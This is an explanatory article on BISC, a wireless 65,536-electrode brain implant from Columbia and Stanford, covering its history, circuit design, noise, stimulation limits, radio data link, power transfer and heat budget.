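# BISC, Columbia's wireless single-chip brain implant, and the AI models that decode its signals

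## What BISC is and who reported it

BISC is a brain implant made of a single silicon chip, 12 mm on a side and less than 50 micrometres (µm) thick, about the thickness of a human hair. A surgeon slides it under the skull so that it lies on the surface of the brain. It draws power from a device on the outside of the head and sends its recordings to that device by radio, so it needs no wires or battery. One face of the chip carries 65,536 electrodes in a 256 by 256 grid, and up to 1,024 of them can record at the same time. The chip can also pass current into the brain through the same electrodes, though the published animal experiments tested only recording.

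A team led by researchers at Columbia University and Stanford University described the device in *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (Jung, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), published online in *Nature Electronics* on 8 December 2025. Columbia issued a press release, *Silicon Chips on the Brain* (Columbia Engineering, 2025), the same day. The news is often dated January 2026 because the trade press covered it a few weeks later. Cavuoto's *Columbia University Spinoff Raises Stakes in BCI Market* (2026) appeared in a January issue and mostly reused the wording of the December release. Draper's *Stamp-Sized Brain Implant Let Your Thoughts Talk to AI* (2026) followed on 12 January.

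The article expands BISC as "bioelectronic interface system to the cortex", but the press release uses "Biological Interface System to Cortex", which Cavuoto copied. Kenneth Shepard, the Columbia professor of electrical engineering who led the engineering work, uses the article's version in a video for Tech Briefs, *A Wireless, Ultra-Thin Brain–Computer Interface for Restoring Function*. A more important discrepancy is the implant's volume, which the release gives as about 3 mm³ and the article gives as 7.2 mm³, the product of 12 × 12 × 0.05 mm.

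The article has 41 authors. Taesung Jung and Nanyu Zeng, both engineers from Shepard's group, are joint first authors. Shepard and Andreas Tolias, a neuroscientist at Stanford, are the corresponding authors. Tolias's laboratory contributed the experiments on vision and the neural networks trained on them. Brett Youngerman, a neurosurgeon at Columbia, worked on the surgery and the pig experiment, and Bijan Pesaran at the University of Pennsylvania contributed expertise on movement. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) partly funded the work, with further support from a medical research programme of the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Zeng has a commercial interest in the device as a principal of Kampto Neurotech, which holds the exclusive licence to the patent.

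### What a brain-computer interface records

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain directly to an external device. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent cases in which patients used a BCI to talk, walk or operate a computer. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain, for instance to produce a sensation of touch.

Most of them depend on one of two kinds of electrical signal. A spike, or action potential, is the pulse of about a millisecond that a single neuron fires when it signals to others. A local field potential (LFP) is the summed electrical activity of many neurons around an electrode, and it rises and falls more slowly. An electrode can sense a neuron's spike from at most about 140 µm away, according to figures collected by Kaszás and colleagues, and researchers in one of the studies they cite could tell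 neurons apart only within about 30 µm. Electrodes can detect field potentials from further away. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings in human patients, the field potentials that clinical electrodes capture reflect large populations of neurons across several cubic millimetres of tissue.

The signals an interface can pick up depend on where its electrodes sit. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp and needs no surgery, but the signal weakens as it crosses the fluid and membranes around the brain, the skull and the skin. *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* gives EEG's spatial resolution as roughly 10 mm.

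Penetrating electrodes, at the other extreme, are thin needles or threads that a surgeon pushes into the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. They come close enough to pick up spikes, and Kaszás and colleagues credit them with the more sophisticated results in people so far. But they also damage the brain. Most neurons within up to 100 µm of a rigid probe can die, scar tissue forms, and the signal gradually gets worse. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* adds that interfaces that rely on spikes usually need frequent recalibration.

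Electrocorticography (ECoG) lies between the two. Its electrodes rest on the surface of the brain without penetrating it, usually beneath the dura, the tough membrane that lines the skull. Neurologists already use ECoG to find the source of seizures in epilepsy patients whom drugs do not help. Micro-electrocorticography (µECoG) uses smaller electrodes packed closely together. According to Jung and colleagues, the best existing µECoG arrays have more than a thousand recording sites less than a millimetre apart. BISC is a µECoG device whose neighbouring electrodes are 26.5 µm apart in one direction and 29 µm in the other.

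To implant BISC, a surgeon has to open the skull and cut the dura, so the phrase "minimally invasive", which recurs in the coverage, applies only to the brain tissue, which the chip spares. BISC also has the usual limit of recording from the brain's surface. Jung and colleagues made the amplifiers fast enough to follow spikes but found no large-scale spiking in their animals, so their reported results are based on field potentials.

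Those results come from three regions of cortex. In a pig, the team recorded from the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and has different patches for different parts of the body. In a monkey, the chip straddled the primary motor cortex (M1), which helps control movement, and the primary somatosensory cortex (S1). In primates, M1 lies just in front of a deep groove called the central sulcus, and S1 lies just behind it. In a macaque, the chip covered parts of the visual cortex, at the back of the head. It lay near the border of areas V1 and V2 and also covered part of V4. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and it responds to simple features such as the orientation of an edge at a particular point in view. V2 and V4 process the signals later and respond to more complex combinations of shape and colour.

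### From the cortex to a computer

The system consists of the implant, a relay station and software. The relay station has a headstage, which sits against the skin directly over the implant, and a processor module connected to it by a cable.

When a monkey looks at a striped pattern, neurons in V1 respond, and the currents around them shift the voltage at a nearby electrode, a square of titanium nitride 14 µm wide, by a small fraction of a millivolt. An amplifier underneath, shared by a block of four electrodes, enlarges the signal. The active channels then pass one at a time through a second, shared amplifier and a converter that turns each voltage into a 10-bit number. A controller on the chip bundles ten of these numbers into a packet, with extra bits for timing and error correction. A transmitter sends the packet as short bursts of a 4-gigahertz radio wave, with a burst for a 1 and no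 burst for a 0. The headstage detects the bursts and passes them down an ordinary HDMI cable to the processor module, a small Linux computer with programmable logic, which reconstructs the data and forwards them over a network to the laboratory's computer. Software there plots the signals as they arrive, and a model called a decoder can use them to estimate what the animal saw or did. Commands travel the opposite way, as does power, which passes from a coil in the headstage to a coil on the chip.

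### Why earlier implants needed a canister

The electronics in that chain take up space. An implant that sends data wirelessly needs amplifiers, converters, a radio and power-management circuits, and the makers of earlier devices mostly assembled these from separate, often off-the-shelf, components. Body fluids would ruin such an assembly, so it goes into a sealed case, the "canister" Shepard mentions. The surgeon must either remove a piece of skull to make room for the case or place it elsewhere, such as in the chest, and run wires up to the brain. *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes another version, in which a short lead runs from probes in the cortex through the skull to a sealed transmitter under the skin.

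Bulk makes an implant harder to place, remove and replace. If the electrodes and electronics are on separate pieces of material, the number of connections that fit between them also limits the number of channels. One earlier wireless surface recorder, described in *Long-Term Sheep Implantation of WIMAGINE®, a Wireless 64-Channel Electrocorticogram Recorder*, had 64 channels. Leaving the electronics outside the body removes the need for a canister but requires a cable through the skin, which restricts movement and raises the risk of infection.

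Neuropixels, a penetrating probe widely used in neuroscience, already has thousands of electrodes on the same silicon as their circuits and records from several hundred at once, but it needs a cable. *A Wireless, Minimally Invasive, Subdural-Contained Brain-Computer Interface with High Spatiotemporal Resolution* (2024), a Columbia doctoral thesis on BISC that Shepard supervised, reports that devices combining electrodes and electronics still had wires, while wireless devices were still bulky assemblies. BISC was an attempt to solve both problems by putting everything, including the antenna, on one chip. The path from electrode to amplifier runs inside the chip, and the surgeon doesn't have to make room for a separate box of electronics.

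This design has drawbacks. Lee and colleagues single out the airtight packaging of a sensor together with its microelectronics as a hard part of full integration, and BISC has thin polymer coatings where older implants have a case. Some of the canister's functions have moved to an external headstage, and the chip runs only while the headstage powers it. The present headstage measures 75 × 75 × 45 mm and weighs 151 g, which Jung and colleagues call too bulky for animals that move freely or for future use in people.

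### From a DARPA contract to the 2025 article

The project began as a response to a much more ambitious programme, Neural Engineering System Design, which DARPA announced in January 2016. DARPA's *Bridging the Bio-Electronic Divide* (2016) set out the goal of an implant no larger than one cubic centimetre that could communicate individually with up to a million neurons, and a budget of up to $65 million over four years. The interfaces then approved for human use had about 100 channels, each combining signals from tens of thousands of neurons. The agency's programme page, *Neural Engineering System Design*, lists three targets: reading from a million neurons, writing to 100,000, and doing both at once with 1,000. The programme was meant to help military personnel with damaged sight or hearing.

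Six teams won contracts in July 2017, four to work on vision and two on hearing and speech. Their approaches had little in common. DARPA's *Towards a High-Resolution, Implantable Neural Interface* (2017) lists, among others, up to 100,000 separate grain-sized sensors, an array of penetrating microwires, and neurons modified to give off light. Shepard's team proposed a design recognisable in the 2025 device, with a single flexible chip laid over the visual cortex and a relay station on the head to power the chip and exchange data with it.

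According to Columbia Engineering's *Researchers Revolutionize Brain-Computer Interfaces Using Silicon Electronics*, the university received $15.8 million over four years, close to a quarter of what DARPA had expected to spend on the whole programme. The plan was to put more than a million electrodes on one chip and to apply to begin human experiments at the end of the four years. Shepard called the timeline very aggressive, and his team argued that only electrodes on the surface of the brain could be non-invasive enough to meet it. The published chip has about a fifteenth of the planned electrodes. The programme's headline number referred to individual neurons, which the chip's recordings do not separate. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

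Shepard's laboratory had built a similar electrode array before BISC. In November 2017, Tsai, Sawyer and colleagues presented a laboratory instrument in *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology*. Its chip also had 65,536 electrodes, each 14 µm wide and 25.5 µm from the next. The researchers laid a piece of mouse retina on the chip, with the retina's output neurons against the electrodes, and recorded spikes at 34,187 electrodes at once.

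The older chip recorded from all its electrodes at once and caught many spikes, so on paper it looks more capable than BISC. But the tissue was pressed against it in a dish, and it sat on circuit boards that fed a processing system running at a gigabyte per second. BISC's radio link carries 108 megabits per second, roughly a seventy-fifth of that. Much of the difference between the two devices arises because BISC has to work inside a living head without a cable.

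Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2023) first presented the wireless version at the 2023 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits, a circuit-design conference. *A Wireless, Mechanically Flexible, 25µm-Thick, 65,536-Channel Subdural Surface Recording and Stimulating Microelectrode Array* describes the chip's circuits and shows field potentials from a pig. The 65,536 channels in the title are the chip's electrodes, and this chip, too, could record from only 1,024 of them at a time.

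A full account followed in 2024 as a preprint, a paper posted before a journal has reviewed it. *Stable, chronic in-vivo recordings from a fully wireless...* (Jung, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported recordings of up to two weeks in pigs and up to two months in monkeys, the same durations as in the journal article's abstract. The preprint is dated 17 May 2024, so the central findings had been public for more than eighteen months when the headlines came. Columbia's December 2025 release lists the journal article under the preprint's title.

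*Nature Electronics* received the manuscript on 21 March 2025 and accepted it on 22 October. By then the author list had grown to include Erfan Zabeh, Anup Das and Joshua Jacobs, who had earlier studied waves of activity that travel across the cortex. The published article includes a long analysis of such waves in V1.

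## Putting the electrodes and amplifiers on one chip

With one wire per electrode, BISC would need 65,536 wires coming out of a 6.8 × 7.4 mm patch. *High-Density, Actively Multiplexed μECoG Array on Reinforced Silicone Substrate* says that wiring makes it difficult to cover a large area with closely spaced electrodes unless the array itself can switch between them, so that many share a wire. One earlier device of that kind, NeuroMatrix, read 1,008 electrodes across about a square centimetre of monkey cortex through fewer than 100 wires, according to *Emerging Materials and Technologies with Applications in Flexible Neural Implants*.

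BISC's electrodes and circuits are on the same chip. Jung and colleagues borrowed the layout from a type of light sensor in which every pixel has its own amplifier. In BISC, a pixel is a block of four electrodes that share an amplifier, and the array has 128 × 128 pixels. The path from an electrode to its amplifier is at most 20 µm long. A long wire carrying a weak signal would act as an antenna and pick up interference from the 13.56-megahertz field that powers the chip, which could push an amplifier far off its resting level. The signal can cross the chip with much less risk once the pixel has amplified it.

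Putting the electrodes and amplifiers on one chip limits the space for each amplifier, which has to fit into 53 × 58 µm along with its switches and control logic. Most of the circuit's unusual features result from this limit.

### The electrode as a capacitor

The team chose titanium nitride for the electrodes partly because it is rough. Bumps a few nanometres high give each 14 × 14 µm electrode more contact with the surrounding fluid than a smooth one would have. The extra contact lowers the electrode's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, to 205 kilohms at 1 kHz. A smooth gold electrode of the same size has about fifteen times the impedance, 3.1 megohms. Lower impedance generally means less noise and less signal lost on the way to the amplifier.

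Titanium nitride also carries signals without a chemical reaction at its surface. Ions in the fluid gather against the electrode, and charge in the electrode gathers opposite them. These two layers of charge, separated by a tiny gap, form a capacitor. Its capacitance is C = 1/(2πfZ), where f is the frequency and Z is the impedance. An impedance of 205 kΩ at 1 kHz gives about 0.77 nanofarads (nF).

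This capacitance solves a problem that every implanted amplifier has. Metal in salty fluid develops a voltage, and two electrodes rarely develop exactly the same one. BISC's amplifiers measure the difference between a recording electrode and a large counter electrode elsewhere on the chip, so the mismatch reaches their input as a steady offset. Field potentials are a fraction of a millivolt, while the offset can be many millivolts. An offset of 10 mV, multiplied by BISC's lowest total gain of 484, would come to nearly 5 V in a circuit that runs on 1.5 V supplies. The output would stick at its maximum, which engineers call saturation, and the brain signal would be lost.

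The usual remedy is a blocking capacitor between electrode and amplifier, since a capacitor passes changing voltages and stops steady ones. Other designs subtract the offset with a feedback loop, or use a converter with enough range to digitise the offset along with the signal. Jung and colleagues had no room for any of these, so they left out the blocking capacitor and relied on the electrode's own capacitance instead. That capacitance is more than a hundred times that of the 5.44-picofarad capacitor in which each pixel accumulates its signal.

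A transistor completes the filter by acting as a very large resistor connecting the amplifier's input to 0 V. The steady offset then falls across the electrode's own capacitance, while faster changes pass through to the amplifier. The filter weakens signals below a frequency of 1/(2πRC), which the user can set between about 4 and 55 Hz by adjusting the transistor. With C at 0.77 nF, the lowest setting implies that R is roughly 50 megohms (an estimate from the published figures). Resting the input at 0 V is also safer, because it leaves no steady voltage between the electrodes and the body of the chip that could drive a current into the tissue.

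The arrangement can reject offsets only up to 25 mV. It also makes the filter depend on parts that vary from channel to channel. At the lowest setting, the cut-off averaged 4.2 Hz across 244 channels, with a standard deviation of 2.3 Hz, so slow signals come through at noticeably different strengths on different channels. In the pig experiment and the monkey movement experiment, the team used a setting of 13 Hz, which weakened slower activity in the recordings but did not remove it.

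### Integrating and chopping

A conventional amplifier continuously outputs an enlarged copy of its input. BISC's pixels instead contain an integrator, which converts the input voltage into a proportional current and uses it to charge a capacitor for 29.4 microseconds. The integrator then passes on the accumulated charge and starts again from zero.

As an example based on the published component values, suppose the signal at the electrode is 100 µV and the amplifier's adjustable bias current is set to 2.5 microamps (µA). The transistors then produce a current of 6 billionths of an amp. Over 29.4 µs, this current adds about 0.18 picocoulombs of charge to the 5.44-picofarad capacitor and raises its voltage by 32 mV, about 320 times the input. The next stage, at its lowest setting, multiplies that voltage by 1.5, which gives the total gain of about 484.

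The integrator was attractive because it also filters the signal without extra parts. Sampling a signal at intervals can make a fast oscillation look like a slow one, just as film can make a wheel seem to turn backwards. Designers prevent this error, called aliasing, by filtering out fast oscillations before they sample. An integrator does this automatically because an oscillation that rises and falls several times within 29.4 µs mostly cancels itself out in the total. The resulting cut-off is about 15 kHz. The integrator's gain also varies by only about 5% from pixel to pixel, although it has none of the bulky feedback components that normally hold an amplifier's gain steady.

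Small transistors are also poorly matched, which creates an offset inside the amplifier, and they produce a lot of flicker noise, a slow random drift that is strongest at the low frequencies where field potentials lie. Designers normally make the input transistors large to reduce both problems, but BISC uses a technique called chopping. Halfway through each integration, switches reverse the amplifier's connections so that its own error counts with the opposite sign while the signal's sign stays the same. Over the whole interval, the signal adds up and the error largely cancels, provided the error has changed little in 29 µs.

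Jung and colleagues give the formula for this effect as sin(ωT/4) × sinc(ωT/4), where T is the integration time and ω is the frequency in radians per second. By this formula, chopping suppresses slow errors well, leaving about half a percent of the amplifier's own noise at 100 Hz. Chopping cannot remove the electrode's offset, which arrives at the input with the signal, and only the electrode's capacitance protects against that offset.

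The design saves area in two other ways. Each group of four electrodes shares one amplifier, which records from them one at a time, so the chip needs only 16,384 amplifiers. The large current sources for stimulation sit outside the array, and only their switches are inside each pixel.

### One gain stage and one converter

At any time, 256 of the 16,384 pixels are active, and they transfer their charge one after another to a single programmable amplifier at the edge of the array. The amplifier takes in charge rather than voltage because the small pixels need compact capacitors, which are markedly nonlinear, so doubling the charge does not exactly double the voltage. Amplifying the voltage directly would limit the whole system to about seven bits of real precision. Moving the charge onto better capacitors outside the array keeps the system linear to more than ten bits.

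The shared stage has four gain settings, which bring the total gain to between 484 and 1,620. The chosen setting applies to every active channel, so the user cannot lower the gain of only one channel that is close to saturation.

Two converters then take turns digitising the samples, which gives each more time per sample and saves power. Each converter compares the voltage with a reference level, moves the reference up or down by half the remaining range and compares again. Ten such comparisons place the voltage on a scale from 0 to 1,023.

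Together, BISC's recording channels produce 8.68 million samples per second. At ten bits per sample, that is 87 megabits per second, and the extra bits in each packet raise it to 108, the radio link's full capacity. That capacity limits how many channels BISC can record and how often it can sample them.

### Choosing which electrodes to record

BISC can divide its total sampling rate among channels in two ways. It can record one electrode from each active pixel, which gives 256 channels at 33.9 kS/s (thousand samples per second) each, or rotate through all four electrodes of each pixel, which gives 1,024 channels at a quarter of that rate, 8.475 kS/s each.

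The user can only select electrodes whose pixels form an evenly spaced 16 × 16 grid. The chip can skip zero to seven pixels between active ones, and the horizontal and vertical spacing can differ.

In dense recording, the chip skips no pixels and uses all four electrodes in each pixel, so it records a solid patch of 32 × 32 electrodes measuring 0.85 × 0.93 mm. In sparse recording, it skips seven pixels between recorded ones in each direction. The recorded electrodes are then 8 × 53 = 424 µm apart one way and 8 × 58 = 464 µm apart the other, and the 256 channels span 6.4 × 7.0 mm, nearly the whole array. The chip can also use intermediate spacings, or record a long strip by skipping seven pixels in one direction and none in the other. It cannot record two separate dense patches at once or a hand-picked set of the thousand best electrodes.

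The array is 128 pixels wide and a dense block is 16 pixels wide, so covering the whole array densely takes 8 × 8 = 64 blocks. The chip records these blocks one at a time, though it can switch between them within 100 µs, as Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023. To map finely what each place on the cortex responds to, the experimenter therefore has to repeat the stimuli for every block. In the monkey vision experiments, the team mapped the top-left quarter of the array this way in 16 recording sessions over eight days. At the same pace, the full array would take about a month.

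At any moment, BISC records from 1.6% of its electrodes in dense mode and 0.4% in sparse mode. The rest let the user move the recorded area in software after surgery, which helps because a surgeon can't place the chip within a fraction of a millimetre of the best spot.

The chip samples fast enough to record spikes, but field potentials need far fewer samples. For the pig and for the monkey's arm movements, the team discarded everything above 300 Hz and kept about 2,100 samples a second, a sixteenth of what the chip had sent. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* suggests that a later version could sample more slowly and record more channels over the same link. Dividing the present data rate by 2,100 samples a second per channel gives roughly 4,100 channels. The existing chip cannot do this because its two modes are built in.

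### Noise

Engineers state an amplifier's noise as the size of the signal at the electrode that would produce the same output. BISC's average noise between 10 Hz and 4 kHz is 7.68 µV with 256 channels and 16.51 µV with 1,024. The team measured this wirelessly, with no signal applied and the chip in salt water inside a metal cage that blocked interference.

The doubling of noise in the 1,024-channel mode is about what we would expect from the circuit's timing. Each electrode still connects to the amplifier for only 29 µs at a time, but the amplifier now cycles through three others before returning to it. The integrator's cut-off therefore stays at 15 kHz, while a channel sampled 8,475 times a second can represent frequencies only up to about 4.2 kHz. Noise above that limit folds down into the recording. This puts roughly four times the noise power in the same band, which doubles the noise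 voltage. Any real activity between 4 and 15 kHz would fold down in the same way, so the mode with the most channels also has the weakest protection against aliasing.

Published noise figures for BISC differ because Zeng and colleagues measured a single test pixel, while the later values are averages over thousands of channels. They reported 4.3 and 8.7 µV for the two modes, about half the later values. The test pixel's inputs were wired together, so these figures leave out the electrodes and the variation across the array. The later averages are a better guide to the noise a user will see, though their standard deviations of 3.1 and 6.9 µV mean that some channels are much noisier than average.

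Most of this noise lies above the frequencies that matter for field potentials. Below 1 kHz, it drops to less than 5 µV with 256 channels and less than 8 µV with 1,024. The article plots the pig's responses to nerve stimulation with scale bars of 100 and 200 µV, and each curve averages 100 repetitions, which cuts random noise tenfold. Amplifier noise did not limit that experiment, but it matters more for a decoder that has to work from a single response.

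### How many channels work

More than 90% of channels work on a typical device, according to the journal article. In bench tests, Jung and colleagues report gain and noise for 15,163 channels in the 256-channel mode (93% of the chip's 16,384 pixels) and 62,245 channels in the 1,024-channel mode (95% of the chip's electrodes). Some of the missing channels may work, because the sealant that held the chip in its test chamber crept over the edge of the array and covered up to 5% of the electrodes.

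More channels were unusable in living brains than on the bench. A saturated channel gives a reading stuck at one end of the converter's scale. In the pig and the monkey movement experiment, the team counted any sample below 3 or above 1,020 as saturated. In the pig, 25 of the 256 channels were dead or permanently saturated before the experiment began, in line with the bench figure, but only 158 (62%) stayed clear of saturation throughout. In the monkey reaching for a target, 180 of 256 channels (70%) stayed clear. For display, the team filled in about 15 saturated channels per session by averaging their neighbours, and about 46 more had no usable substitute.

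The team had already chosen the lowest gain in both experiments, so it could not reduce the amplification further. Electrode offsets beyond the 25 mV limit are a likely cause of the losses. In that case, the losses would be a drawback of leaving out the blocking capacitor. Large slow signals could also have contributed. The monkey's recordings contained a strong rhythm at about 3 Hz, which the researchers attributed to its heartbeat.

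There were so many channels that losing a third of them still left enough to decode from. However, under the addressing rule, the user can't replace a saturated channel with a good one next to it without shifting the whole grid or changing which electrode each pixel uses. For planning an experiment in sparse mode, 160 to 180 steady channels is a more realistic estimate than 256, though it is based on only one pig and one monkey.

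### Stimulation

Two sources outside the array, one for each direction of flow, supply the stimulation current through lines that run past all the pixels. To stimulate, a pixel closes switches that connect its four electrodes to one of these lines. The smallest stimulation site is therefore one pixel, and the chip has 16,384 pixels.

A pulse has three phases. Current flows one way, then an equal current flows the other way to remove the charge delivered by the first. Finally, the chip connects the electrodes to ground to drain any remaining charge, which could damage the electrodes and the tissue. The user can set each phase to last up to 350 µs and choose which direction comes first.

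The stated current range is 10 µA to 1.02 milliamps (mA). The upper figure may be a mistake, because the design formula in Jung and colleagues' supplement allows 1.12 mA and their bench tests include pulses of that size. The difference matters little in practice.

All the active pixels share the same current sources. The journal article describes the stimulation circuits in the pixels as independently programmable, and a user can choose any set of pixels for monopolar pulses, in which the current returns through the counter electrode. But every pixel in the set follows the same pulse in time, and they divide one current among them. In bipolar stimulation, where current flows between two groups of pixels on the array, the groups must also have the same width and occupy the same columns. The chip can therefore deliver a pulse at any of its 16,384 sites, but not a different pulse at each site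 at the same moment. It can switch to a new set of pixels within 100 µs, so it could produce a pattern by stimulating different sets in rapid sequence.

BISC also can't record while it stimulates. To save power, it turns on only one of the two sets of circuits at a time, and switching between them takes about 1 ms. It therefore misses whatever the neurons do in the first millisecond after a pulse. A system that adjusts its stimulation to the brain's response would have to work around that gap.

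Voltage is the tightest constraint on a single site. An electrode's voltage rises as charge builds up on it, and BISC's current sources can work only up to 1.4 V in either direction. Based on the published figures, each pixel's four 0.77 nF electrodes total about 3.1 nF, which gives an estimated limit of 4.3 nanocoulombs (nC) per pixel (3.1 nF × 1.4 V). A 1.02 mA pulse lasting 350 µs carries 357 nC, so one pixel would reach the limit after about 4 µs. Over the full 350 µs, a pixel could sustain only about 12 µA, barely more than the chip's smallest setting.

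Larger currents therefore need many pixels at once. By the same estimate, the strongest, longest pulse needs at least 83 pixels, which form a patch about half a millimetre across. That patch is much wider than the spacing between electrodes, so BISC's fine spacing would help much less with strong pulses than with weak or short ones.

The estimate is rough. It uses a capacitance measured at 1 kHz with a small test signal, and the value can differ for a large pulse. It also ignores the voltage drop across the fluid, which would lower the usable charge. The 1.4 V limit is set by the circuit. The voltage that is safe for the electrode and the tissue over months of use may be lower, and only long-term tests could establish it.

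As of early December 2026, no published result appears to show BISC stimulating the brain of an animal or a person. The published tests of stimulation were done in salt water. Zeng and colleagues demonstrated pulses of varying strength and length in 2023, and Jung and colleagues repeated this with seven current levels and fifteen pulse lengths. Jung and colleagues also report confirming both recording and stimulation during the pig surgery, before closing the dura. They give no data on the stimulation, however, and a check that the circuit responds would not show that the current affected any neurons. The journal article leaves tests of stimulation to future experiments. The studies in patients that Columbia Engineering announced in December 2025 are short recordings during surgery.

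## Sending power in and data out without wires

BISC has no battery and no connector, so the headstage must supply all its power and collect all its data through skin, bone and dura. A magnetic field that alternates 13.56 million times a second carries the power, and pulses of a 4-gigahertz radio wave carry the data. The two links constrain each other because sending each bit takes energy, and nearly all the energy the chip receives turns to heat on the surface of the brain.

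### Pulses of radio

The chip sends a 1 as a short radio burst and a 0 as silence, a scheme called on-off keying. To make each burst, it turns on an oscillator for 1.3 nanoseconds (ns), long enough for about five cycles of the wave. Oscillators normally take time to build up and die away, so Jung and colleagues added one switch that kick-starts the oscillator during the first 0.3 ns and another that shorts it out at the end. Pulses this brief spread over a wide band of frequencies, here about 3.6 to 4.3 GHz, where US rules allow unlicensed transmitters at very low power.

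The receivers at both ends detect only whether a burst of energy has arrived, which keeps their circuits simple. A pulse can reach the headstage by more than one path, so after each detection the headstage ignores all signals for 6 ns while the echoes fade. The bits are 9.2 ns apart, so it is ready in time for the next one.

The chip has a single data antenna, and a switch alternates it between sending and receiving. Each 18.4 ns cycle has room for two outgoing bits and one incoming bit, which gives 108.48 megabits per second (Mbps) out of the brain and 54.24 Mbps in. Because the antenna alternates so quickly, the chip can receive a command to stop while still sending data.

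In the team's simulation, 2 cm of tissue between the antennas weakened the signal by 50 decibels (dB), to a hundred-thousandth of its power. Jung and colleagues then calculated how strongly the headstage must transmit for the chip to misread fewer than one bit in ten billion. They started with the thermal noise at body temperature, −173.6 dB relative to a milliwatt, and added 17 dB for the required signal-to-noise ratio, 77.3 dB for the data rate, 50 dB for the tissue and 5 dB for the receiver's own noise. The total, −24.3 dB, is about 4 millionths of a watt. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allows about ten times that much across a band 500 MHz wide. That margin has to cover differences between chips and changes in the distance to the headstage. The calculation includes only the commands going in, not the faster stream of recordings coming out.

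Some data went missing in the experiment on a monkey's arm movements, and the team filled gaps of up to 11 samples (a third of a millisecond) by drawing a straight line between the samples on either side. Gaps that short matter little for field potentials but could hide part of a spike.

### The data budget

Recording uses the outgoing link's full capacity in both modes, because packaging raises the 87 Mbps of samples to 108.48 Mbps. Each packet holds 100 bits of samples, eight for error correction, and 17 for synchronisation and for keeping the samples in order. The eight check bits let the receiver repair one wrong bit per packet and detect two. The chip has no timing crystal and derives its clock from the 13.56 MHz power signal, so the link's bit rate is exactly eight times that frequency.

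Recording all 65,536 electrodes at 8,475 samples a second would require about 6.9 gigabits per second, 64 times what the link can carry. Sending the present pulses faster would not reach that rate, because a new bit would come every 0.14 ns and each 1.3 ns pulse would overlap the next eight bits.

Sampling more slowly is a more realistic way to add channels. At 1,000 samples a second, enough for most work on field potentials, the same link could carry about 8,700 channels, roughly twice the earlier estimate for 2,100 samples a second. The radio and the converters would not have to change, because the total number of samples per second would stay the same. The rest of the chip would need a good deal of work:

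- The controller would have to activate a grid of about 93 × 93 pixels instead of 16 × 16, with one electrode in each pixel.
- To prevent aliasing at 1,000 samples a second, each amplifier would have to filter out everything above about 500 Hz instead of 15 kHz, and therefore add up its input for some 30 times as long.
- The longer interval would multiply the gain by 30 and saturate the amplifier, so the designers would have to cut the amplifier's bias current by about the same factor. The lowest setting on the present chip is only a quarter of the 2.5 µA in the previous section's example.

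The smaller current would also save power, which the design would depend on. On the ±1.5 V supplies, 8,700 amplifiers at 2.5 µA each would use about 65 mW, as much as the entire chip uses now. But noise rises as the current falls. By a rough estimate from the published figures, noise in the field-potential band would rise from less than 5 µV to more than 10 µV. That might be acceptable for strong responses averaged over many trials, but less so for a decoder that works from single trials.

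Another option is to send less data per channel. BISC transmits every sample without compression. *An Event based Body Coupled Transdural Telemetry for Intracortical Brain Computer Interfaces* (Shi, Nuttin and colleagues, 2026) names power, bandwidth, heat and size as the constraints on small wireless implants, and proposes an event-based link for penetrating electrodes. Event-based systems transmit when an event occurs instead of at fixed intervals. This suits spikes, which are brief and separated by silence. BISC records field potentials, which vary all the time, so it would probably save less.

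*A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* puts BISC's outgoing data rate at more than 100 times that of any other wireless system in its comparison. The 2025 version of the preprint lists one of those systems, WAND, at 1.96 Mbps, which would make BISC about 55 times as fast. Some implants reduce their data before sending them, so a slower link doesn't always carry proportionately less information about the brain.

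### Power through the skin

The headstage's power coil is a square spiral of thick copper, 3.6 cm across. An amplifier drives an alternating current through it, and the changing magnetic field induces a voltage in a second coil in the chip's top metal layers. A rectifier on the chip turns this into a steady voltage of about 2 V, and other circuits convert that into the +1.5 V and −1.5 V supplies.

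At a distance of 1.5 cm, only about 9% of the power reaches the chip (−10.5 dB, according to the article), so the headstage's coil needs roughly 0.7 W to supply the 64 mW that the chip uses. The rest heats the coil and, to some extent, the tissue in between. The actual draw must be higher, because the 9% figure is for a perfectly matched source.

Efficiency also falls as the coils move apart. In the monkey used for the vision experiments, the surgeon cut away muscle over the implant so the headstage could sit close enough. This left 1.5 to 2 cm between the skin's surface and the chip.

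Misaligned coils can deliver too little power or too much. With too little, the chip's voltage drops below 2 V and some functions fail, while any excess turns into heat. To keep power in range, the relay station regularly reads the chip's rectifier voltage. The chip sends the voltage as a three-bit number, covering 2.0 to 2.7 V in steps of 0.1 V, and the headstage raises or lowers its output to keep the reading near 2 V. The coil transfers power best when its circuit resonates at 13.56 MHz, but nearby tissue or a change of position can shift the circuit's resonant frequency. The headstage detects the shift from the current its amplifier draws and corrects it by switching small capacitors in or out.

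These loops can compensate if the headstage slips a little, but not if it comes off. The chip would then lose its power and its clock, and recording would stop at once.

BISC's 64 mW is modest by the standards of earlier implants. *A Fully Implantable Wireless ECoG 128-Channel Recording Device for Human Brain–Machine Interfaces* describes a system that receives 400 mW wirelessly to record 128 channels at 1,000 samples a second each. BISC takes 68 times as many samples per second on about a sixth of the power. However, the older system receives its power in a unit in the abdomen, connected to the head by a cable, so most of its heat probably stays away from the brain, while BISC releases all of its heat on the cortex.

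### Heat and radio exposure

Spread over one 144 mm² face of the chip, 64 mW comes to 0.44 mW per square millimetre. The article cites a guideline of 0.5 mW per square millimetre for neural implants, which would allow BISC 72 mW in total, about 8 mW more than it uses. Counting only one face is cautious, since heat also leaves through the other. But the figure is an average over the whole chip. The radio and digital controller together use up to about 22 mW in a fraction of the area, so parts of the chip may run warmer than the average suggests.

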